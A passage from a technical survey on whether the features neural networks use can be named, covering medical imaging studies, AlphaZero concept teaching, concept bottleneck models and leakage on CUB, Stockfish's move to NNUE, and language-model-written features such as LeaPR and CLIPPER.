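The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where novices also caught up once they were told what to look for, and suggest that finding the feature is harder than using it. That fits both cases, but the bead's shape alone is enough to identify the sex of most chicks, while no single retinal difference is nearly enough to classify an eye.

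Progress since then has been slow. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained networks on retinal images from people with diabetic retinopathy and got AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The networks relied on the central retina in women and on the disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers could not say which features the networks used in those regions. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the best predictions as elusive.

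### Predicting race from X-rays

Even less is known about how networks predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. The AUC for X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

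They then tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race from each one alone:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

Bone density didn't explain the result either, since networks still scored about 0.95 when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up. The information was also spread across the image. When the researchers divided the X-rays into nine parts, a single part was in most cases enough for nearly the same performance as the whole image. Networks still worked when either the fine detail or the broad shapes were filtered out, even when the filtering left nothing a person could recognise.

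The patients' records thus account for at most about a third of the network's improvement over guessing, and they describe the patients, not anything visible in the X-ray. No one has put into words any of the predictive features in the image itself. Those features could still have a short description, since a single property of the whole image, such as a slight difference in texture, would also survive cropping. The researchers checked whether the network relied on differences between machines or hospitals, but networks trained on images from one machine or one hospital did just as well.

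A study of heart ultrasound videos shows that such a prediction can come from confounders. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) found that networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85 at a hospital that had supplied no training data, but predicted race much less well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71.

The researchers suspected that the networks were using confounders, which are other properties more common in one group. They tested this by changing the mix of patients. When White and non-White patients included equal shares of men, the network could hardly predict race. When nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others were women, the AUC approached 0.84, because the network could detect sex instead. Across all the mixes of sex and age they tried, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Changing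 the racial mix hardly affected predictions of sex or age.

Real imbalances are much smaller. At one of the two hospitals, 58.5 percent of White patients and 54.1 percent of Black patients were men, so even a perfect sex detector would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. Illnesses explain more, since a logistic regression on diagnoses such as diabetes and kidney disease predicted whether a patient was White with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks trained at that hospital.

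For these videos, known confounders may explain nearly everything the networks could do. They can't explain the X-ray result in the same way, because similar information from patients' records reached only 0.65 there, far below 0.95. There may be confounders that nobody recorded, and Duffy and colleagues say they cannot extend their finding to other kinds of image. Still, their experiment suggests that the most accurate name for a network's feature might describe a property other than the one the network is supposed to predict.

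### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in its network that chess players did not already have, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play and chooses one. The method searches for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

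v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line, z⁻ is its activity along a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the activity is (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 2) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, so they pick out a property that the chosen line has more of.

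Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

1. They kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The weaker version trained on positions that illustrated the concept and then had to find AlphaZero's moves in new ones. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
2. They kept only concepts that the patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reproduce better than the patterns in human games could. This removed another 27.1 percent of those that were left.

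Out of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
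|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group like Biederman and Shiffrar's, so easier puzzles in the final round or simple practice could explain part of the gain. The researchers did run such a comparison on the weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned a concept much better from positions that illustrated it than from random ones.

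One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards on a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreats it. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king slightly exposed, which in one line of play makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile four moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, which is a natural move but does not provoke the pawn advance. On another concept, which involves gaining space instead of winning back lost material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a puzzle afterwards.

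Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero mostly uses ideas that players already know but prioritizes them differently. Human players learn principles such as getting the king to safety early, and AlphaZero does not follow these when the position requires something else. If this is right, the individual features are easy to name, and the difficulty is in stating the rule that combines them.

The grandmasters closed a little over a quarter of the gap between their first scores and full agreement with AlphaZero without any stated rule. The researchers deliberately taught by example and relied on the players to generalise. They later described some of the concepts in words, but did not test whether those descriptions would help a player who had never seen the examples. The grandmasters may find what they learned as hard to explain as it was to extract from the network.

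## Whether named concepts carry enough information to classify images

A field guide identifies a bird by properties that have names, such as a hooked bill or a yellow belly. The concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a network that is meant to classify pictures in the same way. It is a composition of three functions:

ŷ = f(s(g(x)))

Here x is the picture, and g is an ordinary image network that turns it into a list of numbers people can't interpret. The function s turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "has a hooked bill". The function f, usually a linear model, predicts the label ŷ from these scores alone. The model is therefore interpretable from the scores onwards, and a person can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

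Researchers usually test these models on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, of which 72 used CUB. For each photograph, one online worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had and how certain the worker was of each mark. Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and replaced each photograph's marks with the majority vote for its species, so a photograph that shows only a bird's head still has marks for its legs and tail.

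Picking out one of 200 equally likely species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Eight freely designed yes-or-no attributes could distinguish them, because eight allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and 112 attributes allow about 5 × 10³³. The majority vote also gives each species its own profile, so a bird's full profile is enough to identify its species. If the attributes marked for a photograph don't identify the species, some must be hidden, vague, wrongly marked or different between birds of the same species.

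### What the bird attributes are worth

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the 112 true concept labels for each photograph but not the photograph itself. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing.

Bottleneck models take the photograph as input but are supposed to classify it using only the same 112 concepts, and they do far better. In the audit, a standard bottleneck model reached 72.6 percent accuracy, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, reached 76.9 percent. The models' guesses about the attributes shouldn't be more useful than the real marks unless they contain other information about the species.

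The majority vote is one source of that information. The species-level marks match the marks on individual photographs for only about 82 percent of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the marks that workers were certain about raises this to 84 percent. In nearly two thirds of the mismatches, the worker saw something that the species-level marks leave out, such as a colour that only a minority of the species has.

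A program that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82 percent against the species-level marks, but the bottleneck models score about 95 percent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the species and then report its typical attributes, whether or not they are visible. Some of the mismatches are workers' mistakes, so a program that accurately reported what was visible might score somewhat above 82 percent. Other mismatches would remain, because an attribute such as leg colour can't be seen when the leg is behind a branch.

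Species-level concept labels also make corrections look more useful than they are. The model in Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses each correction to update its other concept scores, and correcting five concepts raised its accuracy on CUB from 72.4 to 96.9 percent. But the corrected values came from the species, so they partly revealed the answer, and a person looking at the photograph could not always supply them.

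An error rate of 18 percent can explain why the true marks do so badly, because many pairs of species in CUB differ in only a few attributes. Suppose that each mark is wrong independently with that probability. If two species differ in 56 attributes, about 10 of those 56 marks will be wrong, and at least 28 would have to be wrong for one species to look like the other. But if the species differ in only four attributes, at least two of the four marks will be wrong for about 15 percent of photographs, and the marks will then fit the other species at least as well. Park's model put Brewer's blackbirds, rusty blackbirds, American crows and three other all-black birds into one group because their concepts are nearly the same.

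### Where the rest of the accuracy comes from

Training on the marks for individual photographs removes the effect of the majority vote, but the standard model still reached 58 percent accuracy and the concept embedding model 68 percent, both above 37.5 percent. When Saralajew and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to the embedding model's concept scores alone, it reached only 52 percent. The rest of the embedding model's accuracy came from the lists of numbers behind the scores, which a user never sees.

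The scores can also contain too much information. To find out how the extra information enters the scores, the researchers trained networks to predict only the concepts, froze the scores, and fitted a linear classifier to them. They then replaced the network with BagNets, which process images only in small patches.

| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
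|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With the largest patches, concept accuracy falls by only 5 points, but species accuracy falls by 29. Much of the species information in the whole-picture scores therefore seems to have come from outside the patch. Some of that loss is to be expected, because a patch of 33 pixels can't show the shape of a whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than its field of view.

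Training the patch network to predict the species as well as the concepts raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent, but concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent because training shifted the concept scores toward values that helped identify the species but described the bird less accurately.

Even a patch network can score a concept from the wrong part of the image. When the network was trained on species-level marks, the patch that contributed most to a concept's score was near the right part of the bird for 80 percent of head concepts, but only 18 percent of body concepts and 1 percent of tail concepts. The network often predicted body and tail concepts from the head, which is usually enough to identify the species. Training on the marks for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46 percent.

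The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to. The concept embedding model's scores fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with about 0.017 when the blur was in a random place. Yet its predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases, and a reader could not have told why from the scores.

Saralajew and colleagues warn against treating 37.5 percent as the upper limit on accuracy from named attributes. A single worker marked each photograph, and a yes-or-no mark can't record how curved a bill is or how dark a wing looks, which a network may legitimately use. Better marks for the same attributes might support much higher accuracy. The 37.5 percent therefore reflects these particular marks, and how much information named attributes could carry is still unknown.

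### When the list itself is too coarse

A list of concepts can also fail when nearly every concept is marked correctly. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested bottleneck models on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and 40 concepts for the parts of objects. A classifier given the true concepts was right only about 12 percent of the time. Forty yes-or-no answers allow about a trillion combinations, but the parts are coarse and many classes share them. Two four-legged animals, for example, will usually have the same parts. Counting bits gives the smallest number of attributes that could be enough, but it can't show that a particular list separates the classes.

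| Model on PartImageNet | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | – | about 12% |
| Bottleneck models with rounded scores | 98% | 9–10% |
| Bottleneck models with unrounded scores | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | – | 77% |

Rounding a concept score to 0 or 1 limits the label predictor's input to whether the concept is present. Bottleneck models with rounded and unrounded scores have nearly the same concept accuracy. But the models with unrounded scores are about 60 points more accurate at the task than the true concepts allow, so their scores must contain information besides the concepts.

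### How to measure leakage

Researchers call this leakage, which means that information about the label reaches the prediction through the concept scores although it isn't part of what the concepts mean. Alshami and colleagues measure it for each concept i with the formula

leakage of concept i = max(0, I(cᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*; y)/H(y))

where y is the label, cᵢ is the model's score and cᵢ* is the true value of the concept. H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the label, and I(cᵢ; y) is the number of those bits that the score supplies on average.

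Suppose there are four equally common species, so H(y) is 2 bits. Two of them have red wings, so the true value of "has red wings" supplies 1 bit, half of what is needed to identify the species. A model gives the red-winged species scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the others 0.2 and 0.1. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But each species has a different score, so the score supplies both bits. The leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove it.

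In Alshami and colleagues' tests, models with rounded scores had almost no leakage by this formula. But the formula misses the main problem with CUB. If the "true" values are the species-level marks, a model can recognise a bird by its head and report the tail colour typical of that species. Its score then matches the mark, so the measured leakage is zero. Rounding doesn't solve this either. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of their whole-picture network, species accuracy stayed at about 72 percent.

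### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary. Concept lists are expensive to make, and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "has scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may fail on reptiles. An accurate model has to get the missing information from the image in some other way.

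Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the listed concepts leave out and the model keeps each concept's contribution separate, so that a user can correct one concept without disturbing the rest.

The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts reached 47.6 percent accuracy. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed numbers, reached 73.3 percent and predicted the 22 concepts about as well. To keep its species predictions dependent on the concepts, training added a penalty for predicting the wrong species when every concept had its true value. With the penalty, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same as in the restricted model, about as many as two runs of the restricted model had in common. Without it, only 2.0 were the same.

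This design makes sense for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes, and the restricted model is much less accurate. But about 26 points of accuracy come from the 500 unnamed numbers, which nobody can interpret. For someone who needs to follow the whole calculation from features to prediction, the result is evidence that these 22 concepts were not enough.

The restricted model's concept scores probably benefit from species-level marks too. With 22 predicted concepts, the model beat the 37.5 percent that Saralajew and colleagues got from 112 true ones.

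### Concept lists written by language models

For most tasks nobody has labeled any concepts, so researchers ask a language model to list them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A program sends the language model six requests per category, such as to list the things most commonly seen around an object. It then deletes near-duplicates, phrases longer than 30 characters, and phrases so close in meaning to a category name that they would give away the label. About 17 of the original 26 phrases per category remain.

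These concept lists are long for the tasks they serve. Park used existing lists of 143 concepts for the 10 categories of CIFAR-10 and 892 for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, though identifying the category takes only about 3.3 and 6.6 bits. A network such as CLIP, rather than a person, usually labels the images for these concepts. It learned from captioned images and measures how well each phrase fits each image.

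*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found phrases that could never help, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice", in published lists for recognising birds in photographs. Lists written for a task can even do worse than general vocabularies. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models that used a general list were 2 to 3 points more accurate on all four networks tested.

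Still, the best results come close to those of an unrestricted classifier. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared bottleneck models with a linear classifier that uses all of the same network's features. ImageNet100 covers 100 ImageNet categories, and Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Task and image network | Bottleneck model | Unrestricted classifier |
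|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The gap on ImageNet100 nearly disappears with Perception Encoder, a newer image network from Meta. The best versions reached 81.6 percent on the full ImageNet and 92.5 percent on CIFAR-100.

Learned concepts can do as well with shorter lists. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB was reasonable with 50 learned concepts and nearly stopped improving at 300. *AnyBottle* (2026) used a small selection of entries from a sparse autoencoder and matched an unrestricted network on most of its data sets. But someone still has to work out what learned concepts mean, while those listed by a language model already have names.

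### Replacing the concepts with random words

High accuracy is not good evidence for a concept list, because a model can achieve it with concepts that have nothing to do with the images. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", or with words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law, and a common type of bottleneck model still scored above 85 percent on ImageNet100.

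The reason is that s and f are both linear in this type of model, so the prediction multiplies the image features by one table of weights and then by another. These two multiplications are equivalent to a single one, which can match the unrestricted classifier. Suppose the network describes a picture with two numbers, a and b, and the scores for two meaningless words are a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b, so the label predictor can recover the network's full description of the picture, whatever the words are.

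In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) calculate how many random scores are needed to recover a network's representation of a picture. If the network represents pictures with d numbers that vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are generally enough to recover the representation exactly, even if the model passes each score through a reversible function. Since m may be much smaller than d, even a fairly short list of meaningless concepts can give high accuracy. Tapli and colleagues' list had 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers ResNet-50 uses to represent a picture.

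Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the concept scores so that the two tables of weights can't merge into one. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points on ImageNet100, which shows that the concepts' meaning had begun to matter. But the model with irrelevant concepts was still right more than half the time on a task with 100 categories.

Another remedy is to let each prediction use only a few concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) notes that a model with a long list of concepts may use "body paint" and "doors" to recognise a cat. Its model sorts pictures through a tree of categories and uses a small set of concepts at each branch. This model is as accurate as ordinary bottleneck models but benefits less from using random words as concepts.

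Using few concepts doesn't help if the concept labels already reveal the image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test of VLG-CBM, a method in which another network labels the concepts in the training pictures. The researchers replaced each concept for recognising birds with a phrase such as "bird pizza", and the model could still identify the right species from one or two of these phrases. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in pictures of species whose list includes it, so the label "bird pizza" could appear only on pictures of certain species and therefore indicated those species.

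### A task with a known list

None of these tests can show how a bottleneck model would do with the right concepts, because nobody knows the right list for birds or for ImageNet. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore invented a task using drawings of robots with nine variable body parts, such as a square or round head. They assigned each robot to one of two types using a rule based on some of these parts. An ordinary network learned to classify pictures of the robots with 88 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained standard bottleneck models with different lists of concepts and corrected all the uncertain concepts on each test robot.

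| Concept list | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| 12 concepts an annotator would notice in the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| 12 concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| 12 single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The bottleneck model beat the ordinary network when it used the right seven concepts and a person corrected its concept scores. When the models used automatically generated concept lists, replacing their scores with the true values lowered accuracy. Rounding the models' own scores to 0 or 1 lowered it by a similar amount. The models had been relying on information that leaked through the unrounded scores, and any correction removed it.

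The annotator's list failed for a different reason. The rule depended on whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat, but the list named the six specific foot shapes in the training pictures, and the test included four new ones. Even after every correction, the model correctly classified only 77 percent of the robots with new feet, compared with 92 percent of the others. The list had no term for "pointed", so corrections could not supply that information.

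## Features written as code by language models

Language models can list concepts in words and also write the programs that measure features, far faster than people can. This makes it possible to test whether hand design failed only because people ran out of time. If so, thousands of machine-written features should close most of the gap to neural networks.

### How a network replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

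In chess, people had put a great deal of effort into designing features and had measured the results. A chess engine searches through possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good each resulting position is. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine, wrote this function by hand, combining concepts such as material (the total value of each side's pieces), mobility (how many moves they have), king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). To test a change, they had the new version play thousands of games against the old one.

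The chess evaluation function ran to a few thousand lines of code and, combined with search, could beat any human. Chess evaluation is compact at that tolerance because C(ε) does not include running time.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the engine. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes only basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand, and that it learned from millions of positions that had been evaluated by searching some moves ahead. The first version had about ten million weights. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can update the network's result without recomputing all of it. Even so, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the engine searched only half as many positions per second as before.

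The network still made Stockfish more than 80 Elo points stronger, enough for an expected score of about 61 percent against the old version. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a gain of about 130 points over the previous release, mostly from the network. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written function otherwise, which added about 20 points. The developers deleted the hand-written function in August 2023. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, it was by then about 250 points weaker than the network, so it would score about 19 percent.

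Volunteers were still testing improvements to the old function when the network overtook it, and they continued to design features for the network's input. In 2026, the Stockfish project added "Threat Inputs" to the network's first layer in version 18. That version was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, though other changes contributed to the gain.

### How LeaPR grows a tree and its features together

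*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) presents LeaPR, a method in which language models write the features. Each feature is a short Python function that takes an input and returns a number, with a one-line description of what it measures. Decision trees then combine the features.

Their main algorithm is a variant of ID3, a classic procedure for growing a decision tree. ID3 picks every test from a fixed list of features. The new version, D-ID3, requests features as it goes:

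1. Start with a single leaf that holds all the training examples.
2. Find the leaf that accounts for the most error.
3. Show a language model the tests that lead to this leaf and some of the examples in it, with their labels. Ask for new features that would tell those examples apart.
4. Run the new functions, and discard any that crash, take too long or return something other than an ordinary number.
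5. Choose the feature and threshold that divide the leaf best. Features written for earlier nodes on the same path are also eligible.
6. Split the leaf and go back to step 2, up to 1,000 times.

For classification, one way to decide which split is best is to measure how mixed the labels are on each side, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each label. The algorithm averages H over the two sides, weighted by their sizes, and picks the split with the lowest average.

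In one run on handwritten digits, a leaf held mostly fives and eights. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a 30-line function that counts "endpoints", meaning ink pixels with only one ink neighbour. A five has loose ends, while an eight consists of closed loops and has few endpoints. Suppose the leaf holds five fives and five eights, so H is 1 bit. If a threshold on the endpoint count sends four eights and one five to the left and the rest to the right, the average H of the two sides is 0.72 bits, compared with zero for a perfect split.

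LeaPR discards the finished tree and trains a random forest on its features, using 500 trees up to 50 tests deep. A full run with GPT-5 mini cost between 50 cents and 5 dollars. Poesia and Sampaio also tried a simpler algorithm, F2, which requests ten features at a time and shows the language model how much the forest relied on earlier ones. F2 never beat D-ID3 when both used the same language model.

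### Results on chess, pictures and essays

For chess, the models learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of White's chances. Each model chose a move by evaluating every position it could reach in one move and picking the best. The last column shows how often it chose the same move as Stockfish.

| Model | Training positions | Prediction error | Best move found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | – | 11.4% |
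| Forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| LeaPR with GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| LeaPR with GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Neural network | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |
| Same network design | 500 million | – | 58.5% |

The raw-board row is the important control because it uses the same kind of forest and the same amount of data. Compared with that row, features written by language models more than doubled the share of best moves found. LeaPR also matched a network trained on 250 times as many positions, partly because it had more chess knowledge built in. Its functions could call a chess library that lists legal moves and attacked squares, while the network received each position as a string of characters and had to learn the rules from examples. The language models had also been trained on what people have written about chess.

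The network kept improving with more data, but Poesia and Sampaio saw negligible benefit from training the forests on more than 200,000 positions. Forests using features from GPT-4o mini had the lowest prediction error but found the best move only half as often as those using features from GPT-5 mini. A likely reason is that the positions a player can reach in one move are very similar, so a feature such as total material helps predict who will win but rarely separates a good move from a slightly worse one.

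On pictures the controls leave much less to celebrate:

| Model | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| LeaPR (F2 with GPT-5 mini) | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| LeaPR (D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini) | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| Best neural network | 98.8% | 90.94% |

The best LeaPR features closed about 40 percent of the gap between raw pixels and the network on digits, but only about 8 percent on clothing. Sen and colleagues' hand-designed features did better on clothing, reaching 91.23 percent accuracy, though with a different classifier. The language models were at a disadvantage because they saw only class names such as "digit 5", not the pictures.

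LeaPR came closest to the best detector in distinguishing essays, stories and news articles written by people from ones written by language models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged, was 98.8. Ghostbuster, a detector built on the word probabilities of other language models, scored 99.0.

One of the three most important features was the fraction of quotation marks that were curly instead of straight. Human texts nearly always used one kind throughout, probably because of the writer's software, while machine-written texts often mixed them. Another feature measured how much of the text was in parentheses. Neither feature reveals much about how people write, and anyone could defeat the quotation-mark feature with find-and-replace. It is unknown how much accuracy would remain after that change.

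A similar shortcut appeared in a set of photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them against the matching background. LeaPR correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84 percent of land birds on a water background. For one misclassified land bird, the descriptions of two of the three most influential features mentioned vegetation. With BagNets, a user had to guess what in a patch produced its score, but LeaPR's feature descriptions and code show this directly.

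### Whether a thousand readable functions make a readable model

A single chess model could use up to 50,000 lines of generated code. At about 40 characters per line, that is 2 megabytes of text, about the length of three novels.

The forest is probably much longer. With the standard settings of Scikit-learn, the software library used here, a tree keeps splitting until nearly every distinct training example has its own leaf. Each tree trains on a random sample containing about 63 percent of the 200,000 positions, so it would have roughly 126,000 leaves and as many tests. Five hundred trees would have about 63 million of each. Each test has a feature number and a threshold, and each leaf has a value, so the forest would contain about 190 million numbers. The neural network in the chess comparison has 270 million weights, so neither description is short by the measure C(ε).

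A person also couldn't follow a prediction from start to finish. Reaching one of 126,000 leaves takes about 17 tests even in a perfectly balanced tree, so the forest runs at least 8,500 tests for each position. Poesia and Sampaio instead explain predictions with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features by how much each contributes. These values summarise the forest's behaviour, and people can compute them for a neural network too. D-ID3 produces one tree with at most 1,000 tests, which would be far easier to read, but the published scores are for the forests.

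The individual features improve on a network's because a reader can check whether the code matches the description. One chess feature is described as measuring "attackers near each king", but its code counts only pieces that attack the king's own square (pieces giving check), so it is zero in most positions. It had the lowest importance of the ten features in that prompt, 0.005, compared with 0.329 for a feature that counts the squares a side's pieces attack. In another set of five features, two with different descriptions compute the same difference in material. A chess player who knows Python could find and fix such mistakes in minutes.

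### Models with only a few rules

One good feature written as code can make a model much shorter. In *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary decision trees to detect whether the letters TATA occur anywhere in a DNA sequence. Each test could examine only one position, so the trees grew deep, memorised the training sequences and did poorly on new ones. A single line of Python solves the task. Huynh and colleagues' method, DEFT, has a language model write features at each node, much as D-ID3 does, but keeps the tree as the final model. They report that these trees outperform other tree methods and rival neural networks.

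Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, went further and had the language model write the whole classifier, one rule at a time. Their system, CLIPPER, borrows its outer loop from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. Every training example has a weight. In each round, the language model sees a sample of up to 100 examples, drawn mostly from those with high weights, and writes one rule. If the rule covers positive examples with total weight p and negative ones with total weight q, its score is

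α = ½ ln(p/q)

apart from a tiny correction that avoids division by zero. CLIPPER then multiplies the weights of the covered positive examples by e^(−α) and those of the covered negative ones by e^α.

Suppose a rule covers positives with a total weight of 0.30 and negatives with a total weight of 0.10. Its score is ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. After the update, each group weighs about 0.17, so repeating the rule would gain nothing. To classify a case, a person adds the scores of the rules that apply to it to a fixed starting value, and answers yes if the total is positive.

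The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings and the amount of data. One rule helps predict which medical calculator applies to a patient's note. It searches the text for a high creatinine value, which suggests a kidney function calculator. A model built from such rules is interpretable at every step from the raw text to the prediction.

On tables of facts about people, the language model's advantage was small. With 1,200 training examples and the same samples of 100, CLIPPER had an error rate of 22.5 percent and SLIPPER 23.4 percent. SLIPPER caught up when it could use all the data, and with 2,000 examples its error rate was slightly lower than that of every version of CLIPPER. Replacing all the names in the tables with meaningless identifiers raised CLIPPER's error rate from 22.7 to 23.8 percent with 250 examples, so meaningful names helped a little.

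The difference was much larger on text. Across five tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a review is positive, CLIPPER had an error rate of 16.4 percent with 750 examples, compared with 26.0 percent for SLIPPER, although both could test only whether certain words occurred. A language model has already learned which words express disappointment, while SLIPPER has to learn each one from the examples. CLIPPER was compared mainly with other rule and tree learners, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by not using a neural network.

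*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) does include such a comparison. Its models use ten features worded as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains sports terminology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, writes the questions and answers them for each text, and a logistic regression combines the answers. After each round, the language model receives the errors and the features that were unnecessary, and proposes replacements.

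| Task | Weighted word counts | Ten features, first attempt | Ten features, evolved | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in online comments (7 classes) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Each test set had only about 100 items, so gaps of two or three points mean little. On news, predicting from ten features scored about 8 points lower than asking the language model directly. On credit risk, the language model alone performed close to chance because it classified most applicants as risky, and the features corrected this. But one of the evolved credit features checks whether an applicant has at least one overdue account of a certain kind, which a program could compute without a language model. The text features do need a language model, so the steps that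 produce them remain hidden.

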